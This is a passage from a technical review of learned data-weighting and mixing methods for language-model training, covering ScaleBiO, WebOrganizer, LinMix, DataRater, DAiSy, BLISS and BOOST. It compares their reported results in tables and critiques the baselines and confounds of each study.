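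In a Chinese–English test like that of Masiha and colleagues, ScaleBiO learned weights close to the validation set's 60:40 ratio. This shows that the algorithm can find a known solution, though counting the validation examples in each language would have given the ratio without any training.

For instruction following, they compared it with methods that pick individual examples. LESS selects training examples whose gradients resemble those of target examples, and RHO-LOSS favours examples on which the current model does much worse than a reference model. GPT-4o graded the answers to MT-Bench, a set of chat questions, out of 10.

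| Method | Unit it weights or selects | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-2-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | None | 6.11 | 6.66 | 5.31 |
| LESS | Example | 6.06 | 7.18 | 7.20 |
| RHO-LOSS | Example | 6.89 | 7.34 | 7.38 |
| ScaleBiO | Source | 7.12 | 7.76 | 7.51 |

ScaleBiO also beat these baselines by 1% to 9% on two sets of mathematics problems. The coarser scheme did better on all three models, which is consistent with the two-source example, where a finer method does worse if it can't measure usefulness accurately enough. But the methods also differ in what they optimise, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of finer weights. A cleaner test would use the same algorithm to learn source weights and example weights. Verma and colleagues make this kind of comparison for dialogue data.

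### Grouping by topic and format

Source weights are of little use when nearly all the text has one source, and many recent datasets come entirely from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Treating each website as its own source creates too many sources. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) reports that a 200-billion-token sample contained 18,500 sites with more than 1,000 documents each and another 14.7 million with fewer.

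WebOrganizer sorts pages into 24 topics, such as health or politics, and 24 formats, such as tutorials or news articles. A large language model labelled a sample of pages, and two small classifiers trained on those labels then labelled the whole corpus. Topic and format were nearly independent. Automatic clustering of the same pages mostly recovered topics and missed the differences in format that the human-designed categories captured.

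Wettig and colleagues chose the weights with an adapted version of RegMix, training 512 small models for each set of groups. They tuned the mix on questions from MMLU and HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, and then trained billion-parameter models on 29 billion tokens. They weighted each of the 576 topic–format pairs by multiplying the learned share of its topic by the learned share of its format, because learning a separate weight for every pair would have taken a lot of compute and been sensitive to noise. The result is a very simple weighting function with two features. The table gives average accuracy on nine tasks.

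| Training data | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Web text in natural proportions | 51.6% |
| Weights by automatic cluster | 53.2% |
| Weights by format | 53.4% |
| Weights by topic | 53.7% |
| Weights by topic and format | 54.6% |
| FineWeb-Edu quality filter | 54.2% |
| FineWeb-Edu filter with topic and format weights | 56.2% |
| DCLM-fasttext quality filter | 55.1% |
| DCLM-fasttext filter with topic and format weights | 56.1% |

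Group weights alone slightly outperformed FineWeb-Edu, a filter that rates the educational value of each page. The topic and format weights produced their largest gain, 7.5 percentage points, on a set of easy science questions that the search had not tuned for, so their benefit extended beyond the two target tests.

The combined rows use weights at two levels. The learned mix sets how much text each group supplies, and the quality filter picks the best pages within each group, so a page on an over-represented topic needs a higher score to be included. This is close to using both the source and the scorer in the two-source example.

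Wettig and colleagues also measured how much of a quality filter's benefit comes from changing the balance of topics and formats. They sampled pages at random in the topic and format proportions that each filter had produced. For FineWeb-Edu, this kept up to 84% of the filter's gain, so most of the benefit came from favouring certain kinds of page. On the same corpus, the procedure did considerably worse for DCLM-fasttext, a filter that looks for text resembling chatbot answers, so scoring individual pages added a good deal in that case.

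### Whether topics beat sources

Peng, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) compared grouping data by topic with grouping it by source in *Unsupervised Topic Models are Data Mixers for Pre-training Language Models* (later retitled *Topic Over Source*). They clustered SlimPajama's documents, had a language model summarise the clusters, and merged the resulting 300 topics into 12. A classifier that assigns documents to these topics was 84% accurate on test documents. They then applied the same mixing methods to the original sources and to the 12 topics, testing 1.3-billion-parameter models on nine tasks.

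Weighting by topic gave higher average accuracy than weighting by source with each method. Under RegMix, accuracy was 44.39 with topics and 43.89 with sources, and under temperature sampling it was 44.67 with topics and 43.81 with sources. Uniform sampling scored 43.49. The gaps are small, and random variation between training runs could explain part of them. However, they all favor topics, and the 0.5-point advantage grew to 0.7 points in models with 3.3 billion parameters.

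The best mix came from a simple heuristic. Peng and colleagues first continued training a model on 30 billion extra tokens, raising the share of one topic at a time. Compared with extra tokens drawn at random, more science raised average accuracy by 1.42 points, relationships by 0.88 and health by 0.79, while more entertainment lowered it by 0.16. They then added ten percentage points to the shares of science, relationships and health, rescaled the mix, and trained on it from scratch. This mix scored 45.23, ahead of DoReMi at 45.00 and RegMix at 44.39 on the same topics. A mix that raised only science, from about 6% to 27%, scored 45.06. The heuristic also beat RegMix when applied to sources, scoring 44.63.

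The heuristic is simple but takes substantial compute, since it needs a trial run for each of the 12 topics. It also had an advantage over its rivals, because its trials measured accuracy on the same kinds of task used in the final comparison, information that DoReMi did not have. The heuristic is effectively a crude outer search with a single large step, and its success suggests that measuring the right outcome can matter more than using a sophisticated optimiser.

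Better groups can also improve existing methods. *GEM* changes the clustering method and reports gains of up to 1.2% when DoReMi and RegMix use its clusters. NVIDIA's *CLIMB* searches over mixes of clusters in several rounds. In one comparison, CLIMB's average accuracy was 60.41, compared with 59.37 for RegMix, 59.16 for DoReMi and 57.93 for a random mix. Researchers have not yet agreed on what the groups should be. In *Rethinking Data Mixing from the Perspective of Large Language Models*, Xu, Sun and colleagues list as open questions what counts as a domain and whether models divide text the way people do.

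Sources still have one advantage because someone usually chose them. Chen, Murray and colleagues found that searches over topics worked better when many of the trial mixes left out some topics, whereas searches over sources worked better when all the trial mixes included every source. They suggest that a crawl contains topics that models learn little from, while developers have already picked their sources for a reason.

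### From 24 groups to 288

Splitting each group into smaller ones should never raise the lowest attainable validation loss, by the nesting argument. In practice, a search over smaller groups can give worse results. Baniecki, Biecek and Pawelczyk (2026) found this in *LinMix* when they went from WebOrganizer's 24 topics to 288 topic–format pairs. They trained billion-parameter models on mixes tuned for ARC, a set of school science questions, and for HellaSwag. The figures are accuracy in percent.

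| Method | ARC, 24 groups | ARC, 288 groups | HellaSwag, 24 groups | HellaSwag, 288 groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural proportions | 43.7 | 43.6 | 54.3 | 54.1 |
| RegMix | 49.6 | 44.9 | 56.3 | 54.7 |
| Olmix | 48.6 | 43.5 | 55.0 | 55.0 |
| LinMix | 51.0 | 51.1 | 56.8 | 61.5 |

With 288 groups, RegMix lost most of its advantage over natural proportions, and Olmix lost all of it on ARC. This happened even though each method had 1,024 trial runs, double the number used for 24 groups and more than the 867 required by the rule of 3(m + 1). The trial models were also larger.

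No group could supply more than about six times its natural share, a cap meant to avoid repeating text. RegMix and Olmix draw their trial mixes from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to generate random proportions. With 288 groups, almost every draw breaks at least one cap unless the draws stay very close to the natural proportions. Trial mixes this similar produce similar models, which gives the regression little variation to fit.

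LinMix makes its trial mixes as different as the limits allow. It takes the groups in random order and fills each to its limit until the mix is complete, leaving out the remaining groups. The next trial uses the reverse order. With these mixes, loss on HellaSwag varied about five times as much between trials, and an ordinary linear regression was enough to estimate each group's contribution.

The comparison may understate what Olmix can do. Chen, Murray and colleagues recommend applying the limits only when choosing the final mix, and in their tests, limiting the trial mixes as well gave worse results. Baniecki and colleagues trained only one final model per mix, so some of the differences may be due to chance. LinMix's gain on HellaSwag may also come partly from the larger trial models. Still, RegMix's losses on both tests show that finer groups can hurt performance if the search does not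 adapt to them.

A learned ratio can do worse than no reweighting. In another experiment, with 40 groups and 4-billion-parameter models, Baniecki and colleagues tuned mixes for the mathematics problems in GSM8K. The model trained on natural proportions solved 21.4% of them, compared with 13.5% for RegMix's mix, 29.4% for Olmix's and 33.7% for LinMix's.

The linear version of LinMix is close to a filter. It gives the maximum allowed weight to the groups with the highest estimated contributions, gives the remaining share to one other group, and drops the rest. For HellaSwag and 24 topics, the four groups at their maximum were health, home and hobbies, food and dining, and adult content. Chen, Murray and colleagues, who tuned for 52 tasks in mathematics, code and question answering, had named adult content as a topic that the best mixes probably exclude. The two judgements need not conflict,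 because a group's weight depends on the validation set as well as the text.

### Weighting functions and free weights

In 2019, Shu and colleagues introduced Meta-Weight-Net, a network that computes an example's weight from its loss. It has one hidden layer of 100 units, and they trained its 301 parameters with one-step hypergradients on a small, clean validation set.

Earlier loss-based rules required the developer to decide whether examples with high loss should get more weight or less. Meta-Weight-Net learned this from the validation data. Its weights rose with loss when some classes were rare and fell with loss when many labels were wrong.

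Because the function's only input is the loss, it gives two examples with the same loss the same weight, whatever their source. It therefore cannot distinguish a hard but correct example from an easy one with a wrong label, or reproduce source weights. DataRater's function takes the text itself as input, so its weights can depend on topic, format and errors, and even on the source if the text reveals it. This requires a far larger network and more data to train it.

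A weighting function can also score documents that arrive after training, and so can topic weights once a topic classifier exists. Free weights can't be applied to new examples. They are better suited to a fixed dataset that is small enough to train on repeatedly, such as the 77,000 human preferences used by Driss and colleagues.

Free per-example weights also have the least evidence behind each value. Baniecki and colleagues prove that, in a linear model of how data affects performance, a group's contribution is the average of its members' contributions. Averaging discards variation within the group, but it also reduces noise. Suppose the error in estimating one example's effect is ten times the effect itself. If the errors are independent, averaging over a source with 10,000 examples reduces the error a hundredfold, to a tenth of one example's effect. The source's average is then easy to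 estimate, even though the ranking of examples within it is mostly noise.

A compromise is to learn a weight for each example, with a penalty for straying from the source average. A very strong penalty gives one weight per source, and a penalty of zero leaves the example weights unconstrained. The developer can choose a strength in between by checking performance on held-out examples that were not used to learn the weights. If the best strength is very high, either the examples within each source are about equally useful or the hypergradients are too noisy to reveal the differences.

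## Evidence from language-model pretraining

Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict ordinary text. Most documents appear only once during pretraining, so researchers score them with a weighting function instead of learning a separate weight for each one. Most methods then use the scores to choose documents, which they weight equally.

### Early tests with a narrow target

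Grangier and colleagues tested learned data weights in 2023 on a language model of about 9.5 million parameters. They wanted the model to predict Reuters news stories and had 10,000 of these, along with 30 million documents from C4, a cleaned collection of Common Crawl web pages. A small two-layer network scored large batches of web pages, and the main model trained on a sample that favoured high scores. SOBA, the warm-start method, updated the small network during training.

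One baseline used a mixing ratio, in which a fixed share of each batch came from the Reuters stories. That share was tuned on held-out data. The table gives the loss per byte on held-out stories, before and after fine-tuning on the 10,000 Reuters stories alone.

| Method | After pretraining | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| C4 only | 1.197 | 0.864 |
| Tuned mixing ratio | 0.860 | 0.846 |
| Classifier that picks Reuters-like pages | 1.099 | 0.892 |
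| Weighting function learned with SOBA | 1.018 | 0.819 |

The mixing ratio did much better than the other methods after pretraining because it was the only one that had trained on Reuters stories directly. Fine-tuning gave the other methods the same stories, and the learned weights then did better than the mixing ratio. When the experiment was repeated with nine parts of the Pile as targets, the learned weights beat the mixing ratio on eight of them after fine-tuning.

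The method did less well on other kinds of data. In English–German translation, it beat plain pretraining but did worse than the classifier. In image classification, it reached 53.9% accuracy after fine-tuning, compared with 54.9% without selection. Grangier and colleagues suggest a quick check that would have predicted this. It measures how often the gradient of a target example aligns better with a batch of target data than with a batch of general data. The rate was 86% for the Reuters stories and 50% for the images, no better than chance.

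### DataRater

Calian and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran the most thorough test of learned filtering in pretraining, using DataRater, their 50-million-parameter function for weighting training data. They took the validation text from the same corpus as the training text, so the aim was to help a model learn that corpus faster.

They used three corpora. C4 had already passed through rules that check the language, delete lines without closing punctuation and remove repeated text. C4/noclean is a less filtered version of it, and the Pile was the least filtered of the three. For each corpus they went through the same steps:

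1. Train a weighting function on that corpus.
2. Use it to discard the lowest-scoring 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of each batch, and train a model of 50 million parameters at each setting.
3. Keep the discard share that gives the lowest validation loss.
4. Train new models of 50 million to 1 billion parameters on the filtered text and compare them with models trained on unfiltered text.

Discarding 75% of the Pile, 50% of C4/noclean and 10% of C4 worked best. These percentages were the same at all four model sizes, so a developer could find them with the smallest model. These are the results for the model with 1 billion parameters, without and with filtering. The last column is the average score on five multiple-choice tests.

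| Corpus | Validation loss | Loss on Wikipedia | HellaSwag accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile | 2.08 → 2.03 | 2.35 → 2.24 | 41.5% → 46.2% | 45.6% → 47.7% |
| C4/noclean | 1.64 → 1.59 | 3.01 → 2.99 | 35.0% → 36.9% | 41.9% → 42.4% |
| C4 | 2.64 → 2.63 | 2.95 → 2.97 | 50.3% → 50.8% | 48.1% → 48.9% |

Across all corpora, model sizes and measures, filtering improved 73 of 84 results. At least six of the 11 exceptions were on C4. Gains on C4 were small throughout, presumably because its rules had already removed most of the text a learned filter would catch.

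The table also lets us compare DataRater's learned filter with C4's hand-written cleaning rules, which Calian and colleagues do not do. The model trained on ordinary C4 averaged 48.1% on these tests, while the one trained on C4/noclean with DataRater's filter averaged 42.4%. The comparison is not quite fair, because DataRater's objective was to predict held-out text from C4/noclean, junk included, and it could only keep or drop whole sequences, whereas the rules also delete single lines. Still, a developer who used this filter instead of the rules would probably have ended up with a worse model.

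### What the filter costs and saves

On filtered text, the 1-billion-parameter model matched the unfiltered baseline with up to 46.6% less compute. That figure accounts for scoring the documents but not for training the weighting function, which takes 58.4% of the compute for one such run. Even at the largest saving, it therefore takes two runs to save more compute than training the function uses. Larger models would offset that compute sooner if the same percentage saving held for them, but Calian and colleagues did not train any models above 1 billion parameters on the filtered text.

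Filtering also requires more raw text. The 1-billion-parameter models trained on about 25 billion tokens, so a filter that discards three quarters of the Pile has to process about 100 billion tokens to supply them. The comparison therefore applies to developers limited by compute rather than by text. A developer with too little text would have to train repeatedly on the documents the filter keeps, which these experiments did not test.

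### Which text scored low

In most parts of the Pile, such as its legal or scientific text, the scores had a long tail of very low values. Even a mild filter therefore removes some documents from most sources, which filtering by source cannot do. It also removes a different fraction of each source, so the proportions of the sources in the remaining data depend on how much text is discarded overall.

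Much of the low-scoring text was plainly defective. Calian and colleagues found wrong character encodings, scanning errors, long runs of blank space, tables of numbers and even private encryption keys. Text in languages other than English also scored low. Such text may have nothing wrong with it, but it helps little in predicting held-out text from the Pile, which is over 97% English. In a fine-tuning experiment that instead used human-curated conversations as the validation data, text from forums, podcasts and the question-and-answer site Quora received much more weight.

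Calian and colleagues also learned weights for single tokens and for whole sources, but filtering whole sequences worked best for their objective. This is close to the test missing from the comparison between ScaleBiO and methods that pick single examples, because the same framework covers both sources and single sequences. They mention the result in one sentence without numbers, so the size of the advantage is unknown.

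A single score per document also means that documents are ranked the same way for every goal. *SkillRater* (2026) extends DataRater to data that combines images and text. Because a single scorer trades one ability off against another, it trains separate scorers for visual understanding, reading text in images, and science and mathematics.

### Validation on a reading task

Two later methods take their validation examples from LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict a word that depends on the wider passage. In *LLM Data Selection and Utilization via Dynamic Bi-level Optimization*, Yu, Han and colleagues (2025) keep every document and weight its loss. Their weighting function has about 370 million parameters and processes eight sequences together, so a document's weight depends on the other documents in the batch. They train in five stages, using equal weights in the first and updating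 the weighting function with one-step hypergradients before each later stage.

The models were trained on 30 billion tokens of SlimPajama, chosen at random or by one of two content-based filters. DSIR picks text that resembles Wikipedia and books. QuRating, used here to pick educational text, relies on a model trained on GPT-3.5's judgements. The table gives average accuracy on nine tasks, without and with the learned weights.

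| Training text | 370 million parameters | 1.3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 44.0% → 45.0% | 46.2% → 47.7% |
| DSIR | 44.3% → 44.7% | 46.8% → 46.8% |
| QuRating | 46.6% → 46.9% | 48.3% → 49.7% |

At both model sizes, filtering with QuRating alone did better than applying learned weights to randomly selected text. The weights are more useful when added to a good filter than when used instead of one, though the gain from adding them is very small at 370 million parameters.

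The gain on random text at that size is also fragile, because about four fifths of it comes from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. Without BoolQ, the average rises by only 0.2 points. BoolQ scores vary a lot in small models, and the baseline's fell from 58.1% to 52.9% between the third and fourth stages. The result for the 1.3-billion-parameter model is more convincing because several tasks improved, including HellaSwag by 4.2 points.

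Reusing the weighting function learned with the smaller model added about 9% to the compute for training the larger one. When the prompt included two worked examples, the weights raised average accuracy from 47.6% to 48.7%. Training on twice as much random text raised it to 51.4% but doubled the compute. The weights therefore improved accuracy more per unit of added compute, not counting the compute used to learn them.

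*BLISS* (Hao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses the scores to select documents. To train a 1-billion-parameter model, it uses a proxy model and a scoring model with 160 million parameters each. The proxy trains on weighted text, and the implicit formula gives the change in scores that should lower the proxy's loss on LAMBADA. An extra term in the proxy's training loss keeps its predictions close to those of the large model. Without that term, average accuracy fell by 1.4 points in a test with a 410-million-parameter model.

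They divide C4 into five parts and first train the large model on random text from the first part. For each later part, they retrain the scorer, keep the highest-scoring fifth of the documents and continue training the large model on those.

After 25 billion tokens, the 1-billion-parameter model averaged 47.9% on nine tasks, compared with 46.4% for random text and 47.5% for MATES. MATES is an earlier method that measures how single documents change the loss on LAMBADA and trains a small network to predict this change. At 410 million parameters, the model averaged 45.9%, compared with 44.5% for random text and 45.7% for MATES. The larger run used about 11% more compute than it would have with random selection, mostly because the scorer had to process all the candidate documents.

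BLISS's advantage over MATES was 0.2 points at 410 million parameters and 0.4 at 1 billion. Hao and colleagues also trained models of 2.8 billion parameters on text selected in the smaller experiment. BLISS started 0.7 points behind MATES there, when both models had trained only on random text. Since a gap that large appeared without any selection, the advantages at the two smaller sizes are too small to trust. The 2.8-billion-parameter result is better evidence, because BLISS led by 1.4 points after three rounds despite starting behind.

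### Whether the weights should change during training

Both methods update their scores as the model learns, which adds computation and complexity. Yu and colleagues compared updating with using the final weighting function from the second stage onwards. Updating gave 45.0% and the fixed function 44.5%, a difference that could easily be chance. In the Reuters experiment, a fixed function did as well as a changing one, with losses of 1.044 and 1.047. There is little evidence so far that updating the scores during training helps.

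The length of training may matter more than model size. Wan, Zhang and Jin (2025), in *Computational Budget Should Be Considered in Data Selection*, trained small networks to fit a line with ripples. One dataset contained only points on the straight line, and the other covered the ripples too. The simple data gave the lower validation loss after a little training, but the full data did after more. DataRater's discard shares were stable across model sizes, but every model in those experiments trained on roughly 20 to 26 tokens per parameter, so the shares may not carry over to longer runs.

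### Results from 2026

*DAiSy* (Fan and Jaggi, 2026) reduces the computation needed to score documents. An ordinary training step already computes most of what a one-step hypergradient needs, so the method obtains the value for each document in the batch with little extra computation. It then trains a linear function to predict these values from an embedding, a fixed list of 768 numbers that summarises a document's content, so the large model never has to process a rejected document.

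The DAiSy experiments used models of 124 million and 720 million parameters, trained on 33.6 billion tokens of FineWeb, a filtered web corpus. The validation set was 721 pages that the FineWeb-Edu classifier had scored highly. At 720 million parameters, average accuracy on eight tasks was 49.0% with random selection and 52.2% with FineWeb-Edu itself. DAiSy reached 52.9% when it kept one sixteenth of the candidate text and 53.1% when it kept one sixty-fourth.

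A learned selector can thus do slightly better than the filter that supplied its target. But keeping one sixty-fourth of the data requires processing more than 2 trillion tokens, and when Fan and Jaggi limited the pool to 10 billion tokens, most of the benefit of selection disappeared. Selection also made models worse at predicting ordinary web text. The loss on held-out FineWeb rose from 2.59 to 2.82 when DAiSy kept one sixteenth of the data, about as much as with FineWeb-Edu.

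DAiSy did no better than random selection when its validation set was ordinary FineWeb pages, which is consistent with DataRater's small gains on C4. Yu and colleagues reported an average gain of 0.6 points with held-out SlimPajama text as the validation set, but without BoolQ the average fell. So in corpora already cleaned by rules, learned selection has clearly helped only when the validation set differed from the training text.

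Fan and Jaggi also compared methods at equal compute. In the time random selection took to complete a run at 124 million parameters, MATES reached a worse loss on the test tasks (3.573 against 3.519), because much of that time went into training its scorer. This extra compute matters less for larger models. Hao and colleagues calculate that MATES adds 13% to the compute for a model of 1 billion parameters. Still, beating MATES on the same number of tokens is not enough to show that a method is worth the compute it uses.

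The largest model in these experiments is Llama-2-7B, which *BLADE* (2026) continues training on 5 billion tokens of mathematical web text. Like ScaleBiO, it uses a penalty method with two copies of the model. The second copy also trains on the validation data, a set of worked mathematics problems, and restarts from the main model's current parameters every 1,000 steps. The method drops the 40% of tokens on which the second copy has the smallest advantage over the main model.

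BLADE averaged 43.8% accuracy on nine mathematics and science tests, compared with 33.8% for training on all the text and 41.1% for RHO-1, the token-level version of RHO-LOSS. It took 42% longer than training on all the text and 11% longer than RHO-1. The ten-point gain over training on all the text is much larger than the gain in any of the experiments that start from scratch. However, the validation problems closely resemble the tests, and no baseline added those problems to the training text. In the Reuters experiment, that kind of mixing was the strongest method before fine-tuning.

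### How many of the baselines were source-based

Few of these experiments compared learned weights with rules about sources.

| Experiment | Largest model | Main baselines | Source-based baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grangier and colleagues | 9.5 million | C4 only, classifier, earlier weighting methods | Tuned ratio of web pages to target text |
| DataRater | 1 billion | Unfiltered text | Learned source weights, without figures |
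| Data Weighting Model (Yu and colleagues) | 1.3 billion | Random, DSIR, QuRating | None |
| BLISS | 2.8 billion | Random, MATES, content filters | None |
| DAiSy | 720 million | Random, FineWeb-Edu, embedding similarity, MATES | Equal shares per language, in one test |
| BLADE | 7 billion | All text, random, MATES, RHO-1 | None |

For BLISS and most of the DAiSy runs, the omission is understandable because the pool was web text with no named sources to weight, though a developer could still have filtered by website. Yu and colleagues used SlimPajama, which does label its sources. They say that quality varies widely within each source and that source and quality are only weakly related, but they don't test a mixing ratio. In a second experiment, BLADE selected from a blend of SlimPajama and mathematical web text and improved average accuracy from 49.9% to 51.7%. No run changed only the proportions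 of the blend, so it is unclear how much of that gain a mixing ratio would have produced.

DAiSy's multilingual test suggests that a fixed ratio of languages can protect against a failure of learned selection. The pool contained six languages and was half Chinese. The validation set represented all six equally, yet at one setting the selector raised the share of Chinese to about 80%, and losses on the other five languages became much worse. In another run, Fan and Jaggi gave each language an equal share of the candidate text and added high-quality web pages to the validation set. The share of Chinese then stayed below a third, and accuracy was higher than with random selection from the same balanced pool, by 0.7 points on one multilingual test and 0.3 on another. Since they changed the pool and the validation set together, the balanced shares may explain only part of the improvement. Random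 selection, which involves no learning, also improved when the shares were equal, with losses 0.05 to 0.08 lower on three held-out sets.

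## Evidence from fine-tuning on human and synthetic data

Fine-tuning is a more direct test of source rules than pretraining, because its data often comes from a few labelled sources of different quality. A developer may have a few thousand good examples and can generate many more with a language model. The simplest rules are to leave out the generated examples or to mix them in at a fixed ratio.

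Neither using all generated data nor discarding it works for every task. In *Not All LLM-Generated Data Are Equal*, Kuo, Liao and colleagues (2024) trained small text classifiers on more than 3,000 generated examples per task. On two of three tasks, these classifiers did worse than ones trained on 200 to 400 real examples, but on the third, detecting irony in tweets, the generated data improved accuracy. To address this, they weight each generated example by the probability of its label under a model trained on real data, divided by the label's probability under a model trained on generated data. This density ratio for labels needs no bilevel optimisation. Two studies from 2026 instead learn the weights from validation performance.

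### How BOOST weights conversations

Verma and colleagues designed their method, BOOST, for tasks that take several turns. A training example is a trajectory, the full record of one conversation or shopping session, and each trajectory gets one weight. They used three tasks:

- In Twenty Questions, the model asks yes-or-no questions to identify a hidden object. The reward is the number of questions left when it guesses correctly, or zero if it fails.
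- In Car Dealer, the model plays a salesperson who negotiates with a buyer. The reward is the number of turns left when they agree, or zero if they don't.
- In WebShop, the model searches a simulated online shop for a product that fits a description. The reward is the share of requested attributes that the purchase matches.

GPT-2 was fine-tuned for the first two tasks and Llama-3-8B for WebShop, both on recorded trajectories without live practice. One training method, Monte Carlo regression, teaches the model to predict the reward that will follow each possible response, and the model then favours responses with high predictions. The other, ILQL, also estimates the reward expected from the current situation, and the model favours responses predicted to exceed it.

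Verma and colleagues call their existing trajectories "real", but language models generated those too. *LMRL Gym* (2023), the source of the Twenty Questions and Car Dealer data, describes starting with conversations written by GPT-3.5, then having two trained models talk to each other to produce the full dataset. GPT-4 produced the 2,000 WebShop trajectories. For the synthetic data, the model being fine-tuned started from the first two steps of an existing trajectory and generated the rest, including both sides of the interaction. The experiments therefore compare two kinds of machine-generated data and include no human data.

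The weighting function is a small network that takes an embedding of the trajectory as input. The pretrained model computes this embedding once, before training starts. A softmax over each training batch turns the network's outputs into weights that sum to 1. BOOST learns this network with the penalty method that ScaleBiO uses, in which one copy of the model trains on the weighted data and another trains on both the weighted data and the validation data.

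To keep training stable, BOOST updates one component at a time, restarts the second copy from the first in every round, and updates the weighting function more slowly than the model. In a test on WebShop with little training data, the full method reached a reward of 0.433. With none of these three changes, it reached 0.196, less than the 0.24 from ordinary training on the existing trajectories. All four variants without the restart reached 0.27 or less, so the restart seems to matter most.

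### A bound with three terms

Verma and colleagues prove an upper bound on the average time that the trained model needs to complete a new task:

average time on new tasks ≤ weighted average time on training tasks + C × H × √((K + log(2/δ)) / effective sample size) + task shift

H is the maximum number of turns, C is a constant, and K measures how far fine-tuning has moved the model from its pretrained state. The bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ. The task shift is the largest difference, across all models under consideration, between a model's average time on the new tasks and its average time on the weighted training tasks.

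The effective sample size appears because a single training task can change the weighted average by at most H times its weight. The combined effect of chance across all tasks therefore scales with the square root of the sum of squared weights, which is one over the square root of the effective sample size. For example, if H is 20 and K + log(2/δ) is 10, the middle term is 2 turns times C at an effective sample size of 1,000. If the weights become so uneven that the effective sample size falls to 250, the term doubles to 4 turns times C.

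Adding synthetic trajectories can increase the effective sample size, which shrinks the bound's middle term, but it can also increase the task shift. Giving more weight to good trajectories can lower the first term but reduces the effective sample size. The bound is of little use for choosing weights, because the task shift is a worst case that a developer can't measure directly, and the proof treats the weights as fixed, whereas BOOST learns them from the data.

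### Results on the three tasks

The experiments test whether a model can handle unfamiliar categories. Verma and colleagues put 60% of the categories, such as fruits, car brands or types of clothing, in the training set. They divided the trajectories from the other categories between validation and test sets, then tested the models in live simulators. The low-data settings used 2.5% of the training data for Twenty Questions, 10% for Car Dealer and 30% for WebShop. The table gives the average reward.

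| Training method and task | Data | Existing, unweighted | Existing and synthetic, unweighted | Existing, weighted | BOOST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo, Twenty Questions | Low | 1.01 | 1.01 | 2.90 | 3.46 |
| | High | 2.22 | 2.19 | 3.83 | 3.48 |
| Monte Carlo, Car Dealer | Low | 26.73 | 31.08 | 36.28 | 40.92 |
| | High | 32.27 | 35.09 | 41.31 | 41.42 |
| Monte Carlo, WebShop | Low | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
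| | High | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| ILQL, Twenty Questions | Low | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| | High | 2.60 | 2.04 | 5.38 | 5.83 |
| ILQL, Car Dealer | Low | 27.22 | 25.94 | 29.08 | 34.91 |
| | High | 35.33 | 33.00 | 37.55 | 37.36 |
| ILQL, WebShop | Low | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| | High | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.36 |

Adding synthetic trajectories without weights lowered the reward in eight of the 12 settings and raised it in three. Dropping the synthetic source would therefore usually have been better than keeping all of it unweighted.

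BOOST had the highest reward in nine settings (the paper's text gives ten). It led in all six low-data settings, though its advantage over weighting the existing trajectories alone was never much more than two standard errors. Since all six gaps favored BOOST, they are still fairly good evidence that synthetic data helps when other data is scarce. With more data, BOOST and weighting the existing trajectories alone each won three of the six settings, and no gap reached two standard errors. A developer with plenty of existing trajectories could have dropped the synthetic source and weighted the rest without a measurable loss in reward.

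The standard errors come from 64 test runs of each trained model, so they don't include variation between training runs. The full method scored 0.40 on low-data WebShop in the main comparison and 0.433 in the stability test, which suggests that this variation isn't negligible.

### Whether the weights caused the gains

BOOST and the weighted baseline both do much better than unweighted training, but they also train on more data. The copy of the model that Verma and colleagues call the primary policy takes gradient steps on the validation trajectories, which come from the same categories as the test tasks. They do not mention training the unweighted baselines on these trajectories.

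The extra data may be substantial. Verma and colleagues say they kept the validation set small, but the appendix describes low-data cuts only for the training data. If the categories are about equal in size, the stated proportions give these numbers of existing trajectories in the low-data settings:

| Task | Training set | Validation set |
|---|---|---|
| Twenty Questions | 600 | 4,800 |
| Car Dealer | 264 | 528 |
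| WebShop | 360 | 240 |

On these figures, the primary policy in Twenty Questions trained on eight times as many trajectories from the test categories as the unweighted model did from other categories, and that difference alone could explain a large gain.

Training details also suggest that the weights themselves did little in some settings. The penalty strength α multiplies the whole training signal for the weighting function, and for Twenty Questions with Monte Carlo regression it starts at zero. The weights can't change until α rises, yet this setting has the largest relative gain, from 1.01 to 3.46. For WebShop with ILQL, the listed batch size is one trajectory, with gradients summed over 16 batches. A softmax over a single trajectory always gives a weight of 1, so the weights had no effect unless the softmax covered all 16. BOOST still earned 0.38, compared with 0.27 for unweighted training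 on the same mix.

The learned weights may also have been nearly equal. The appendix compares a good and a bad synthetic shopping session. In the good one, the model buys a suitable T-shirt in the right size. In the bad one, it clicks on a product that wasn't in the search results and never recovers. The good session's weight rose 5.2% from its starting value and the bad session's fell 2.8%, so the good session counted only about 8% more. If half of all trajectories had the higher weight and half the lower, the effective sample size would be 99.8% of the actual number of trajectories. Such a small difference in weight can hardly account for a rise in reward from 0.23 to 0.40.

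BOOST restarts the primary policy from the other copy and then trains it mainly on validation data, which resembles ordinary training on the mix followed by brief fine-tuning on the validation set. For WebShop, where α starts at 0.1, the validation loss initially counts ten times as much as the training loss in those steps. Running BOOST with all the weights fixed at equal values would show how much of the gain comes from this procedure and how much from the weights.

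### Whether source predicts the weight

Verma and colleagues compared each trajectory's final weight with its starting value. The weights varied within each source and overlapped between the two. Some synthetic trajectories gained weight, and some existing ones lost it. They conclude that this "underscores the need" for learned weights over source-based filters and fixed mixing ratios.

The overlap shows that the weighting function learned something other than a rule about sources. But random weights would overlap in the same way, so finding out whether the function's distinctions improve the model requires comparing the performance of trained models.

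Pan and colleagues learn one weight for each source, but none of the four methods that Verma and colleagues compare does this. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether weighting individual trajectories works better than learning one weight for the existing data and one for the synthetic data.

Verma and colleagues did not test a tuned fixed ratio either. They generated one synthetic trajectory for every training trajectory, so the unweighted mix was always 1:1. A developer could easily try ratios such as 4:1 or 10:1 and choose between them on the same validation set. The 1:1 mix often did worse than the existing data alone, so it represents fixed ratios poorly.

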